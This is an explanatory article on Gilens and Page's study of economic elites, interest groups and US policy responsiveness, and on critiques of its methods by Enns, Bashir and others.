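# Gilens and Page on economic elites and US policy, and the use of their finding in arguments about AI wealth

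## The question and the data

Political scientists have long argued about who influences US federal policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested four rival answers statistically. They concluded that economic elites (people with great income or wealth) and business groups have substantial independent influence, while average citizens have little or none. The article draws on data that Gilens had used in *Affluence and Influence* (2012) to compare the influence of poor, middle-income and affluent Americans. Gilens told Princeton Alumni Weekly, for *Ignoring the little guy*, that he had expected high-income people to have more influence but had not expected the middle class to have so little.

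The claim drew unusually wide attention for quantitative political science. Gilens and Page circulated a draft in the spring of 2014, months before the journal printed it, and by 1 May they were explaining it on *The Daily Show*, a satirical television news programme. BBC News ran the headline "Study: US is an oligarchy, not a democracy". That label came from the press, and "oligarchy" appears in the article only as the name of another scholar's theory. The article ends with the conditional claim that if powerful business organisations and a small number of affluent Americans dominate policymaking, then America's claims to being a democratic society are "seriously threatened".

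Peter Enns, a Cornell University political scientist and a critic of the finding, counted more than 8,250 academic works that cite this line of research and 26 *New York Times* articles since 2012 that refer to it (*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, 2026). He complained to the statistician Andrew Gelman that much of the coverage presents "no influence" as literally true, as though nothing the public did could matter (*Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"?*, 2026). People also use the finding as a premise in arguments that fortunes made from artificial intelligence will turn into political power.

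### Four theories of who governs

Gilens and Page sorted a large literature into four ideal types. *Majoritarian electoral democracy* is the view that elections make governments follow the average citizen. Its best-known formal version is the median voter theorem. If voters' preferences fall along a single dimension, such as left to right, two parties competing for votes will both adopt the middle voter's position, because a party that moves away from it loses voters in the middle to its rival.

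According to theories of *economic-elite domination*, people with high incomes or great wealth get the policies they want on the issues that matter to them, even though elections go on as usual. They do this by financing politicians and lobbyists, and through foundations and think tanks.

The other two theories attribute policy mainly to organised groups. *Majoritarian pluralism* goes back to James Madison. Its adherents think that competition among many groups produces roughly what citizens as a whole want, partly because officials also heed unorganised interests that might organise if provoked. Adherents of *biased pluralism* think instead that corporations and business and professional associations dominate, because they can organise more easily than the general public. They draw on the economist Mancur Olson's point that a large, scattered public has trouble organising because people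 enjoy the benefits of a campaign even if they don't join it.

Gilens and Page worked out how much independent influence each set of actors would have under each theory. A group's independent influence is the effect of its preferences on policy when the other groups' preferences are held constant.

| Theory | Average citizens | Economic elites | Mass-based groups | Business groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
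| Majoritarian electoral democracy | substantial | little or none | little or none | little or none |
| Economic-elite domination | some | substantial | little or none | some |
| Majoritarian pluralism | some | little or none | substantial | substantial |
| Biased pluralism | little or none | little or none | some | substantial |

Gilens and Page acknowledge that more than one of these theories could be partly true. Each already had evidence behind it, but researchers had nearly always studied one set of actors at a time, which tends to make whichever actors they study look influential.

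### From survey question to data point

Gilens and a team of assistants spent more than a decade collecting questions from national opinion surveys that asked whether people favoured or opposed a change in policy. Each survey had 1,000 or more respondents, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. For the years 1981 to 2002, they found 1,923 questions that had a plain for-or-against answer, concerned a specific policy the federal government could decide, and were not conditional. They then dropped questions without a breakdown of answers by income, questions about constitutional amendments or Supreme Court rulings, and questions where the outcome was partial or unclear, which left 1,779 cases.

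Income was the awkward part. Polling firms sort respondents into brackets, and the brackets differ from survey to survey. Gilens dealt with this by fitting a curve to each question separately, a method called quadratic logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·x + c·x²

Here p is the share of people in favour and x is income. Using the logarithm of the odds on the left-hand side keeps the estimated share between 0 and 100%. The squared term lets the curve bend, so that support can be higher among people with middle incomes than among the rich or the poor. Gilens then used the curve to estimate support at fixed points of the income distribution, chiefly the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which in 2012 were household incomes of about $12,200, $51,000 and $146,000. The 50th percentile represents the average citizen, and the 90th represents what Gilens calls the affluent. The affluent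 stand in for economic elites because national surveys reach too few truly rich people to measure their views.

Gilens checked how much the curve distorts the answers by comparing the fitted figures with the actual answers to 451 questions from 1981 to 1987, for which the pollsters had used identical income brackets. The two differed by about 2 percentage points on average. The check covers only a quarter of the questions, and it tests only the curve's shape, since Gilens had fitted the curves to the same answers. Still, it suggests that little is lost at this step.

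The assistants then searched news reports, government data and *Congressional Quarterly* to find out whether the government had made the change within four years of the survey. Under the coding manual, *Representational Inequality Data Coding*, a result close to the proposal (the suggested figure is 80% of it) counts as adoption, and one far from it (20%) counts as failure. Anything in between is "partial", and these are among the cases that Gilens dropped. A change that Congress later reversed still counts as a change. Some questions are about keeping an existing policy, such as stationing American troops in South Korea. Gilens reversed the answers to these so that "favour" always meant favouring a change. In the Korean example, the coders would record a change if at least 20% of the troops left.

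The abortion pill RU-486 is an example of how a policy is coded. The data include only the level of support at each income level and whether the policy change happened within four years of the survey question. Approving the pill would have been a change, so the answers don't need to be reversed. In the bands given in Gilens's book, support was between 40 and 45% at the 10th income percentile, between 45 and 55% at the median, and between 60 and 65% at the 90th. The Food and Drug Administration approved the pill in September 2000. Under the four-year rule, a survey question from 1998 would therefore count as a success, while the same question from 1993 would count as a failure.

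### Slopes, and the pull of the status quo

With 1,779 such cases one can ask whether more popular proposals pass more often. Enns writes the standard model as

Policy = α + β × Preferences + e

where e covers everything besides opinion that affects the outcome. The number β is the slope of the line: how much the chance of adoption rises as support rises. Political scientists call this responsiveness. A flat line means that support makes no difference. The intercept α sets the height of the line, and so how readily proposals pass whatever people think of them.

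Gilens used a logistic version of the model and converted its coefficients, which are hard to interpret directly, into probabilities. For the public as a whole, the predicted chance that a policy change is adopted is 19% when 20% of people favour it and 43% when 80% do. The chance rises by about four percentage points for every ten-point increase in support.

Policy changes were adopted more often when more of the public supported them, but the rate stayed low. Gilens and Page report that changes with narrow majority support came about roughly 30% of the time, and changes that 80% of the public favoured only about 43% of the time. The 43% matches the point on Gilens's fitted curve. The plain count is slightly higher, as the government adopted 48% of the 240 proposals with at least 80% support.

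Gilens and Page attribute this status quo bias to the design of American government, which has two chambers of Congress, a separate executive, and rules that let minorities block legislation. The differences between policy areas fit that explanation. At 80% public support, the predicted chance of adoption is 72% in foreign policy, where the president can often act without Congress, and 31% in social welfare, where Congress usually has to legislate. Because the study counts only changes adopted within four years, it must miss some that came later, but probably not many, since most of the changes it counted came within two years.

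Even when the affluent and interest groups both strongly backed a change, it was adopted only about 56% of the time, so the low figures should not be read as a sign of elite power.

### Why agreement is poor evidence of influence

The status quo bias also makes it misleading to measure influence in the most obvious way, by counting how often a group gets what it wants. Gilens gives a hypothetical example in which the government adopts four of sixteen policies. Group A favours eight policies, of which three pass, and opposes eight, of which one passes. Group B favours four, of which one passes, and opposes twelve, of which three pass. Each group gets what it wants on ten of the sixteen. Yet A's support triples a policy's chances, from one in eight to three in eight, while a policy has the same one-in-four chance whether B favours it or not. B gets its way so often because it opposes most of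 the policies and most policies fail.

A and B differ in the correlation between preference and outcome, which is 0.29 for A and zero for B. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things move together along a straight line, with 0 meaning no such relationship. The steepness of the line is a separate measure, called the slope.

A second problem, which slopes and correlations don't solve, is that Americans at different incomes mostly want the same things. Enns reports that across Gilens's policies, support at the 50th income percentile and support at the 90th correlate at 0.94. The correlation between the 10th and the 90th is 0.84. When each group is considered separately, as its support goes from 20% to 80%, the predicted chance of adoption rises from 23% to 41% for the poor, from 21% to 42% for the middle, and from 17% to 45% for the affluent. By this measure,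 all three groups appear to influence policy, and the affluent appear to have somewhat more influence than the other two.

Even if officials listened only to the affluent, policies would still be adopted more often when more average citizens supported them, because the two groups usually like the same policies. If officials listened only to the average citizen, the affluent would look influential for the same reason. Earlier researchers had found that federal policy agrees with majority opinion about two-thirds of the time. Gilens and Page accept that figure but object to treating it as proof that the majority caused the policy, since the agreement could be what they call "democracy by coincidence".

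Gilens has used two ways around the overlap. One is to set aside the policies on which people agree. In the book he concentrated on policies with a preference gap, meaning a difference of more than 10 percentage points between two groups' support. Only 723 of the 1,779 cases, including RU-486, have such a gap between the poor and the affluent, and only 322 have one between the average citizen and the affluent. If officials heed only one of the two groups, the slope for that group should remain in these cases and the other group's slope should fall toward zero.

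The alternative is to keep all 1,779 cases and include every group in a single regression, as Gilens and Page did in 2014. In effect, this tests whether, among policies the affluent like equally well, those more popular with average citizens pass more often. But because the two groups' opinions are so closely correlated, the data contain few informative comparisons, and modest errors in measuring either group's opinion can change the result. Gilens estimated the average citizen's influence to be near zero with both methods. Enns disputes that either method can support that conclusion.

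### What the data leave out

Pollsters chose the issues, and they tend to ask about matters in the news. The cases therefore include few obscure policies, such as a tax break for one or two companies, which a business group might win unopposed. Gilens and Page argue that this makes their estimate of group influence too low, and that a public with little influence on prominent issues is unlikely to have more on technical ones. Both arguments seem reasonable, but they are inferences about policies that nobody measured.

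The polled issues range more widely than the proposals Congress seriously considers. The data therefore include some cases in which officials kept a popular idea off the agenda, but do not distinguish them from cases in which officials considered the idea and rejected it.

The study takes public opinion as given. If wealthy people or interest groups persuade the public to want what they want, the survey records only the resulting agreement, and this might explain part of the high correlation between income groups. Gilens and Page acknowledge this, but reply that persuasion cannot have inflated their estimate of the average citizen's influence by much, because that estimate is already close to zero. This is a fair answer on that narrow point, but it leaves open how much power the persuaders have.

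The latest questions in the main file are from 2002, and their four-year windows closed in 2006. The codebook, *Variable Descriptions for DS1, DS2, and DS3*, describes a larger file of 2,355 questions that adds the years 1964 to 1969 and 2005 to 2006. Neither file has questions from after 2006.

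## Who gets their way when income groups disagree

Across all 1,779 policies, Gilens estimated a logistic slope of 0.31 for people at the 10th income percentile, 0.37 for the 50th and 0.49 for the 90th. A slope of 0.49 means that the log-odds of adoption rise by 0.49 for each one-unit rise in the log-odds of support. The groups' opinions overlap so much that the slopes for the poor and the middle could simply reflect their agreement with the affluent.

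To find out, Gilens sorted the policies by how far apart the groups' opinions were and estimated the slopes again.

| Difference in support | Poor | Affluent (compared with the poor) | Average citizen | Affluent (compared with the average citizen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 5 to 10 points | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Over 10 points | 0.02 | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |

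The bottom row gives the famous result. On the 723 policies with a preference gap between the poor and the affluent, the predicted chance of adoption rises from about 20% to about 47% when support among the affluent rises from 20% to 80%. It stays at roughly 34% when support among the poor rises by the same amount. The average citizen seems to do no better than the poor, but that estimate comes from only 322 policies and is imprecise. Its margin of error includes a slope of about 0.26, more than half the slope for the affluent.

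The poor and the middle didn't seem to gain influence by agreeing with each other either. On 192 policies, they held similar views and both differed from the affluent by at least 10 points. The slopes relating each group's support for a policy to its adoption were 0.03 for the poor, 0.06 for the middle and 0.54 for the affluent. Even people at the 70th income percentile had a slope of only 0.16 when they disagreed with those at the 90th, too small to distinguish from zero.

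Gilens considered whether greater unity or education could explain why the affluent get their way more often. He found that the affluent were about as united as the other groups, with two-thirds of them agreeing on about half of the questions. Slopes rose a little with education among people of similar income, but much more with income among people of similar education.

Income groups disagree on social issues as well as economic ones. In *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 1 of 3)* (2012), an article for the political science blog The Monkey Cage, Gilens wrote that the affluent are more conservative on taxes, regulation and trade but more liberal on abortion and school prayer. He expected that a government equally responsive to everyone would tax more progressively, regulate business more strongly, allow more prayer in public life and allow less access to abortion. Social welfare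 policy was a partial exception to the general pattern. It was the only one of four policy areas in which the middle's preferences still had a statistically detectable relationship with policy outcomes when the groups' preferences diverged.

### Counting the wins

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) counted how often each side wins, which slopes don't show. Among the same 1,779 policies, they found only 185 on which a majority of the affluent, whom they call the rich, wanted one thing and a majority at the 50th percentile wanted the other. The two majorities agreed on the other 1,594, nearly 90%.

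| Who favoured the change | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent, against the middle (107 policies) | 40 | 67 |
| The middle, against the affluent (78 policies) | 20 | 58 |

A group wins if the government adopts a change it favours or fails to adopt one it opposes. By this measure, the affluent won 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 (47%), a difference that chance could easily produce. When Branham and colleagues counted only the 101 disagreements in which the two groups' support differed by at least 10 points, the affluent won 56 and the middle 45.

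The status quo bias complicates this nearly even count, in which the affluent won 98 times and the middle 87. Most changes fail, and the middle opposed 107 of the 185 while the affluent opposed only 78. If the government had ignored both groups' preferences and adopted about 32% of each kind of proposal, the middle would have won about 98 times and the affluent about 87. Adoption rates give a fairer comparison. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the affluent favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured. Branham and colleagues report this difference as just statistically significant (p = 0.05) and conclude that the affluent do slightly better without dominating.

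They also checked what kinds of policy each side won, coding 166 of the 185 as liberal, conservative or neither. Affluent wins leaned somewhat to the right. Over the middle's objections, the affluent got 15 conservative changes and 8 liberal ones, including approval of the abortion pill RU-486, and they blocked 20 liberal and 11 conservative proposals that the middle favoured. In 22 years of questions, every change the middle won over affluent opposition was liberal or neutral. The proposals it blocked were split almost evenly, with 21 conservative and 20 liberal. On economic questions, the affluent won mostly by blocking change. Of 19 economic changes that the middle favoured and the affluent opposed, 16 failed.

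The poor got their way least often. The government adopted 19% of the changes that only the poor favoured, compared with 38% of those that only the middle favoured and 39% of those that only the affluent favoured. Changes that no group favoured passed 24% of the time. Some of these categories are small (the middle stood alone on 24 policies), so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

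Branham and colleagues count 51% support the same as 90%. Gilens had already argued in The Monkey Cage that differences in the degree of support can matter as much as differences between majorities, since strongly supported policies pass considerably more often than weakly supported ones. Branham and colleagues' appendix partly supports him. Among policies that both majorities favoured, 44% passed when support was higher among the affluent and 35% when it was higher among middle-income people. Most of the apparent advantage of the affluent therefore comes from questions on which the majorities agree, which a count of disagreements leaves out.

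### Coincidence and influence

If middle-income voters have no influence, it is odd that they don't vote out the politicians who ignore them. Enns (2015) offered an explanation in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*: these voters get about what they would get if officials listened to them, even where income groups' preferences differ.

His argument is about rankings. Suppose 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on each issue, but both rank schools first. Officials who can't do everything and start with the most popular proposal will start with schools whichever group they follow. The two groups' rankings are similar in Gilens's data. Even among policies with a gap of more than 10 points, middle-income and affluent support correlate at 0.68.

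Enns then reversed the influence Gilens had found. He gave middle-income Americans the slope Gilens had estimated for the affluent, 0.47, gave the affluent no influence, and recalculated each policy's chance of adoption. About two-thirds of the new predictions fell within the margin of error of the old ones. When he did the same with strong Democrats and strong Republicans in the years around 2000, 76% of the predictions fell outside the margin of error. He suggested that party might matter more than income for who feels represented.

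In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens (2015) replied that he had never denied the overlap, and that agreeing with policy is not the same as influencing it. He also thought Enns had overstated the overlap. In passages that Enns quotes, Gilens wrote that the affluent are twice as likely as the middle class to see policies they strongly favour adopted, and that there isn't enough coincidence to keep the middle class satisfied.

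In his rejoinder, *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), Enns pointed out that the "twice as likely" figure came from 5.1% of the data. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those policies, about 20 outcomes would have been different between 1981 and 2004. That is 1.1% of all the proposals, but more than a fifth of the 90 or so in the subset. Enns also conceded that the overlap might be misleading if proposals popular with the middle and unpopular with the affluent never get onto the agenda, because pollsters would then have no reason to ask about them.

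Enns and Gilens were partly answering different questions. Enns's finding would help explain why middle-income voters aren't angrier even if Gilens were entirely right about influence. But coincidental agreement helps these voters only as long as the affluent share their views. Whether they have any influence of their own depends on the slopes, and in 2015 Enns took these from Gilens.

### How selecting on gaps distorts the slopes

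By 2026 Enns no longer accepted them. In a new article, he argues that dropping the policies on which people agree, which had seemed the most natural part of Gilens's method, produces Simpson's paradox. In this paradox, a relationship that exists within each part of the data shrinks, vanishes or reverses in the combined data.

He first split the 723 gap policies into those the affluent favour more than the poor do and those they favour less. Within each set, policies with more support are more likely to be adopted, whether that support is measured among the poor or the affluent. But at any given level of support, the policies that the affluent favour more than the poor do are more likely to be adopted than those they favour less. Enns calls this difference the group intercept.

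In an invented example with four policies, the chance of adoption is 0.10, plus 0.003 for every percentage point of support among the poor, plus 0.25 if the affluent favour the policy more than the poor do.

| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Who favours it more | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | the affluent | 0.41 |
| B | 50% | 70% | the affluent | 0.50 |
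| C | 50% | 30% | the poor | 0.25 |
| D | 80% | 60% | the poor | 0.34 |

From A to B, support rises by 30 points in both groups and the chance of adoption rises by 0.09. The same is true from C to D. Within each pair, the slope is therefore 0.003 per point of either group's support. But a single line fitted through all four policies has a slope of about −0.001 for the poor and about 0.004 for the affluent.

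The 0.25 bonus causes this. It goes to A and B, the policies the poor like less, so on a graph of the poor's support it raises the left side of the line and cancels the upward slope. On a graph of the affluent's support, A and B are further to the right, so the bonus makes the line steeper. Anyone who saw only the pooled lines would conclude that officials ignore the poor, even though the formula includes the poor's support.

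Selecting on gaps makes this worse because it removes the policies in between, where the groups' support is nearly equal. It also forces support levels in the two halves further apart. If the affluent's support for a policy exceeds the poor's by more than 10 points, the poor's support can't reach 90%. The affluent are also more often the more supportive group in Gilens's data, which adds to the imbalance.

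Enns tested the argument with a simulation. He generated 1,000 artificial datasets with the same averages, ranges and correlations as the real one. In each, he gave the poor and the affluent the same slope, 0.164, and included a group intercept of the size found in the real data. Then he applied Gilens's method, keeping only the policies with a gap between the two groups. The typical estimates were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost identical to Gilens's 0.02 and 0.46. So Gilens's results are what one would expect even if both groups' opinions counted equally.

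"Equally" needs qualifying, because the simulation includes the group intercept. In the real data, that intercept is 1.18 in log-odds when the model includes the poor's support, which more than triples the odds of adoption for policies that the affluent favour more. The simulation shows that Gilens's method can miss real responsiveness to the poor, but not that a world without any tilt toward the affluent would produce his results.

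Two further tests used the real policies. In the first, Enns used coarsened exact matching, discarding policies until, at each level of support, the number that the affluent favoured more matched the number they favoured less. Since there are many ways to choose which policies to drop, he repeated the matching 1,000 times. According to the article's supplement, the typical slope rose from 0.02 to 0.44 for the poor and fell from 0.46 to 0.31 for the affluent. In the second test, he kept all 723 policies and added the group intercept to the regression. The slopes were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

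The same problem shows up outside the study of income. Two articles that applied the gap method to Gilens's data on men and women found that policy ignores women's preferences or even moves against them. When Enns compared partisans in the same way, Democrats and independents seemed to have had no influence for more than two decades. These results are hard to believe, and each disappeared once he matched the policies or added the intercept. These examples are probably the most persuasive part of his case for readers who distrust simulations.

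### What the corrected slopes can't show

Enns shows that 0.33 and 0.31 do not prove that the poor and the affluent have equal influence. He simulated two more scenarios, one in which only the affluent influence policy and one in which only the poor do, and analysed both with the matching technique.

| Simulated world | Estimate for the poor | Estimate for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups count equally | 0.30 | 0.34 |
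| Only the affluent count | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Only the poor count | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The three worlds are indistinguishable. Even on policies where the two groups disagree, their support correlates at 0.60, so adoption still rises with the support of a group that has no influence if the other group has it. The invented example has the same defect because support differs by exactly 20 points within each pair. One could rewrite the formula using the affluent's support, adjust the constants, and get the same four chances of adoption.

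Gilens's method can therefore miss influence that exists, and the corrected methods can produce false positives. Enns concludes that researchers can't tell from the gap policies whose preferences officials follow. His conclusion refutes the claim that the data show officials ignoring the poor and the middle, but officials may still be ignoring them. Enns thanked Gilens, among other colleagues, for comments on the article. Neither Gilens nor Page appears to have published a reply.

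### Is the group intercept an advantage?

On his statistics blog, Gelman asked Enns: if policies are more likely to become law when the affluent favour them more than the poor do, isn't that roughly what people took from Gilens?

Enns answered that the mechanism is not the one Gilens claimed, in which officials respond to the affluent and not to others. If Gilens were right, a policy's chance of adoption would rise with support among the affluent but not with support among other groups, and the estimates no longer show that pattern. Enns also finds it implausible that officials respond to the difference between two groups' support, because they seldom know what it is.

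His second answer was that the intercept may not benefit the affluent. In a 1986 poll, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor favoured cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Because the affluent were slightly more favourable, the cut belongs to the half of the data with the higher chance of adoption. But about 83% of the affluent opposed it, so a higher chance of adoption would hardly benefit them. Similarly, 81% of the affluent and 94% of the poor wanted government help for students who couldn't afford college. That policy belongs to the half with the lower chance of adoption, although most of the affluent wanted it too.

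One reader of the blog replied that this still sounded like an advantage, and the reply has some merit, because an advantage can be relative. A majority of affluent people oppose Medicare cuts, but an even larger majority of poor people do, so a system that favors such policies departs further from the wishes of the poor than from those of the affluent.

The size of the intercept suggests that an influence other than attention to the affluent or the poor is probably at work, and that it happens to favour the kinds of policy the poor like less. When Enns holds the affluent's support constant, the odds of adoption are still about twice as high for policies that the poor like less than the affluent do as for policies that the poor like more. Attention to the affluent can't explain this difference, since their support is the same in both cases, and attention to the poor would have the opposite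 effect.

The political scientist Robert Erikson, whom Enns quotes, suggested in 2015 that issues dear to lower-income people face a harder political environment. Enns says that environment could include organised interests, the superrich and politicians' own views. Gelman had similarly found that political differences between Republican and Democratic states tracked the opinions of their higher-income voters much more closely than those of their lower-income voters, and he thought this could happen without politicians responding directly to the higher-income voters. On this evidence, Enns is right that the intercept doesn't show officials obeying people at the 90th percentile, and Gelman is right that outcomes still disfavour the poor. Of the influences Enns lists, only organised interests can be examined directly with Gilens's data, because Gilens also recorded where 43 of them stood on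 each policy.

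## The 2014 model of citizens, elites and interest groups

Gilens took many of the 43 groups from *Fortune* magazine's "Power 25" lists of powerful lobbies and added business interests that the lists lacked. He recorded how strongly each group favoured or opposed a policy. In the 2014 article, he and Page put these positions into a single regression with the preferences of average citizens and the affluent.

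### Measuring where the lobbies stand

Gilens and Page summarised the groups' positions on a policy in one number:

net alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(A + 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, F is the number of groups in favour and A is the number against. A group that only somewhat favours or opposes the change counts as half. The formula adds one to each number because a side may have no groups, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

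Suppose three groups strongly favour a hypothetical bill to cap bank charges, two somewhat favour it and one strongly opposes it. Then F is 4, A is 1, and the net alignment is ln 5 − ln 2, or about 0.92. Another strong supporter would add 0.18, but if the bill had no supporters, the first strong one would add 0.69. Each extra group on a side therefore counts for less than the one before. The index also gives every group the same weight, however much money or effort it spends on the policy.

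### Coefficients and probabilities

| | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with the others included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page rescaled each measure so that its lowest value in the data is 0 and its highest is 1. A coefficient of 0.76 means that the predicted chance of adoption is 76 percentage points higher for the policies the affluent like most than for those they like least, if the other actors' positions stay the same. Few policies lie near those extremes. When support among the affluent rises from one in five to four in five, the chance of adoption rises from about 18% to 45%. The chance stays near 30% regardless of how many average citizens support the policy.

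The three measures together account for only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes (an R-squared of 0.074), so the model leaves out most of what decides whether a policy passes. A low R-squared is common when the outcome is yes or no, and it doesn't make the coefficients wrong.

Gilens and Page also split the interest groups into business groups and mass-based groups. Business groups, such as the Chamber of Commerce and the American Bankers Association, had a coefficient of 0.43. Mass-based groups, such as trade unions, the retired people's association AARP and the National Rifle Association, had a coefficient of 0.24. Individual groups of each kind had roughly equal influence, but business groups had more in total because the data include more of them. Neither kind reliably represents the public. Enns reports that public support for a policy has a correlation of only 0.13 with the position of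 the mass-based groups and −0.07 with that of the business groups.

These results led Gilens and Page to favour the theories of economic-elite domination and biased pluralism over the two majoritarian ones.

### The correction behind the near-zero estimate

The 0.03 for average citizens didn't come from an ordinary regression. An ordinary regression gave coefficients of −0.93 for average citizens and 1.66 for the affluent. Taken literally, the negative coefficient would mean that officials acted against what average citizens wanted. Gilens and Page called these figures implausible and blamed errors that affect both groups' measured opinions at once.

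Such errors can produce a negative coefficient when the true effect is zero. Suppose only the affluent influence policy, and a survey question's flattering wording adds ten points to everyone's measured support. Officials don't react to the wording, so the policy is less likely to pass than the affluent's inflated score suggests. The average citizen's score is inflated too, so a negative coefficient on it can cancel the inflation in the regression. The coefficient for the affluent is then too large.

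To estimate the shared error, Gilens found 161 sets of questions that pollsters had asked in similar forms within the same year. Without shared error, two income groups' answers should move together as closely across different versions of a question as they do on the same version. They moved together less closely across versions, and Gilens attributed the whole difference to shared error. For middle-income and affluent respondents, this error made up 17% of the covariance (the correlation before scaling), and removing it lowers their correlation from 0.94 to 0.78. Gilens and Page then used linear regression because they couldn't apply the correction to logistic regression.

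A standard formula shows how much depends on this step. If two measures have the same spread, and one leaves the interest groups aside, the average citizen's coefficient is

(0.64 − r × 0.81) / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the two groups' preferences, and 0.64 and 0.81 are the coefficients each group has on its own. Swapping those two numbers gives the coefficient for the affluent.

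| Correlation (r) | Average citizens | The affluent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 0.78 (Gilens's correction) | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| 0.86 | −0.22 | 1.00 |
| 0.94 (no correction) | −1.04 | 1.79 |

The approximation is close to the published figures with and without the correction. The average citizen's coefficient is zero only if r is about 0.79, almost exactly the value Gilens's correction gives. The coefficient for the affluent is larger at every value of r because 0.81 is larger than 0.64.

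### How secure is the correction?

Enns argues that Gilens overestimated the shared error because some of the paired questions differ in substance. In one pair, pollsters asked about making privacy violations a criminal offence and about laws that could put the offending companies out of business. Support for the harsher law was 13 to 16 points lower in every income group. Gilens's method counts such a difference as error, although people may have preferred the milder law. Opinion can also change between two surveys in the same year.

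His third reason is sampling error, since only about 100 of a typical survey's 1,000 respondents are near any one income level. In his simulations, chance typically produced a discrepancy 18% as large as the one Gilens had found for the middle and the affluent, and it could reach 65%. But chance could just as easily have made Gilens's figure too small, so sampling error makes the figure imprecise rather than inflated. An error of 65% in either direction would put the correlation anywhere from 0.68 to 0.88. The average citizen's coefficient would then be between about 0.17 and −0.35, by the formula above.

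If Enns is right that the correction is too large, the average citizen's coefficient falls below zero. Hardly anyone thinks that officials set out to defy the average citizen, so a negative coefficient would suggest that the model leaves something out. One possible omission is whatever lies behind the group intercept, because that also makes policies pass more often when the affluent like them more than other people do.

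Enns reran the three-group model from Gilens's book with 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections. In 12.0% of them, the poor or middle-income group had a positive and statistically significant coefficient. Including the combinations that gave an implausible negative coefficient raises the total to 56.1%. Enns counted every combination equally, however far it was from Gilens's estimates, so these percentages aren't probabilities. But they show that the conclusion depends on a quantity nobody knows accurately.

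Enns's most dramatic test is poor evidence that average citizens have more influence than the affluent. He replaced the correction for shared error with one for random error, and the 2014 result reversed: the coefficient was 0.98 for average citizens and −0.18 for the affluent. When he applied both corrections together, the coefficients were −10.02 for average citizens and 11.14 for the affluent. Correcting for random error raises the correlation between the groups, which was already 0.94. Gilens estimated that 82% of the variation in measured public support is genuine. If that holds for each income group, the corrected correlation would be 0.94 divided by 0.82, or 1.15, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. The reversal therefore looks like a sign that the model has broken down.

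The estimate for interest groups hardly moved in these tests. It was 0.55 under either correction and 0.45 under both.

### Bashir's simulation and Gilens's reply

In 2015, Omar Bashir, a political scientist at Princeton, tested whether the model would detect the average citizen's influence if that influence were real. He generated artificial data in which the average citizen had a true coefficient of about 0.4, the affluent had 0.76, and the two groups' preferences correlated at 0.78. In more than 20% of the datasets, the regression estimated the average citizen's coefficient as essentially zero. Bashir concluded that the method was too unreliable to measure how much influence middle-income people have.

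Gilens replied in 2016 that the simulation was flawed. A high correlation between two predictors makes estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, and the standard error of 0.08 already reflects the lost precision. He recalculated the standard errors from 2,000 random resamples of the real data and got almost the same figures.

He also found two errors in how Bashir had built the datasets. Bashir had set the true coefficient at 0.41 for a continuous outcome, then converted the outcome to yes or no, which reduced the coefficient to 0.30. Bashir had then kept only the roughly 2,500 of 50,000 datasets in which each group's coefficient, estimated on its own, was close to the one in the real data. In those, the average citizen's coefficient had a mean of 0.11. Without these two steps, fewer than 1% of the datasets gave a result near zero.

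Gilens has the stronger argument in this exchange. The fact that so few of the datasets resembled the real one is even some evidence against a true coefficient of 0.41. But both men fixed the correlation at 0.78, which assumes that Gilens's correction is exactly right. His reply shows that, if the correction is accurate, chance is unlikely to have hidden a large influence. It doesn't address the doubts that Enns raised about the correction ten years later.

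Bashir had other objections, which the reply leaves alone:

- Gilens and Page wrote that when average citizens disagree with elites or organised interests, "they generally lose". But the middle won nearly half of its disagreements with the affluent, as Branham and colleagues also found. Even against the affluent and the interest groups combined, average citizens got their way 30% of the time, and the affluent did so 32% of the time against the other two.
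- If one swaps the coefficients of 0.03 and 0.76, the model predicts almost as many of the policy changes correctly.
- Many of the cases overlap. At least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement count as separate victories for the affluent, although they all concern one decision.
- Business has more total influence than mass-based groups partly because Gilens chose to add business groups to the *Fortune* lists.

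The first objection is numerically correct, and Gilens himself pointed out in 2015 that the evidence doesn't show average citizens always losing. But it is weak evidence about influence, for the same reasons that win counts are misleading. The second is a problem for the claim that the affluent "dominate", though the preferences of two such similar groups will always predict similar outcomes. The overlap between cases matters more for the model itself, because the 1,779 cases contain less independent information than the standard errors assume.

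Gilens and Page answered their critics in May 2016 in *Critics argued with our analysis of U.S. political inequality*, an article on the political science site Good Authority. They called some of the criticisms sensible and others mistaken, and maintained that none of them, alone or combined, undermined the central claims. That still seems right for the claim that interest groups have influence of their own. The ranking of the affluent above average citizens also holds up within the model, as long as the correction is roughly the size Gilens estimated. The claim that average citizens have almost no influence is much less secure.

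### Treating the public as one group

Because the income groups are so hard to separate, Enns suggests using the public as a whole instead. He estimated a logistic regression that included the public and the two kinds of interest group. The coefficient was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-based groups. The difference between the public and business groups is not statistically significant. When he corrected for random error, the public's coefficient was nearly twice that of business groups (2.73 against 1.41). These coefficients are on a different scale from those in the 2014 model, so 3.11 is not comparable with 0.76.

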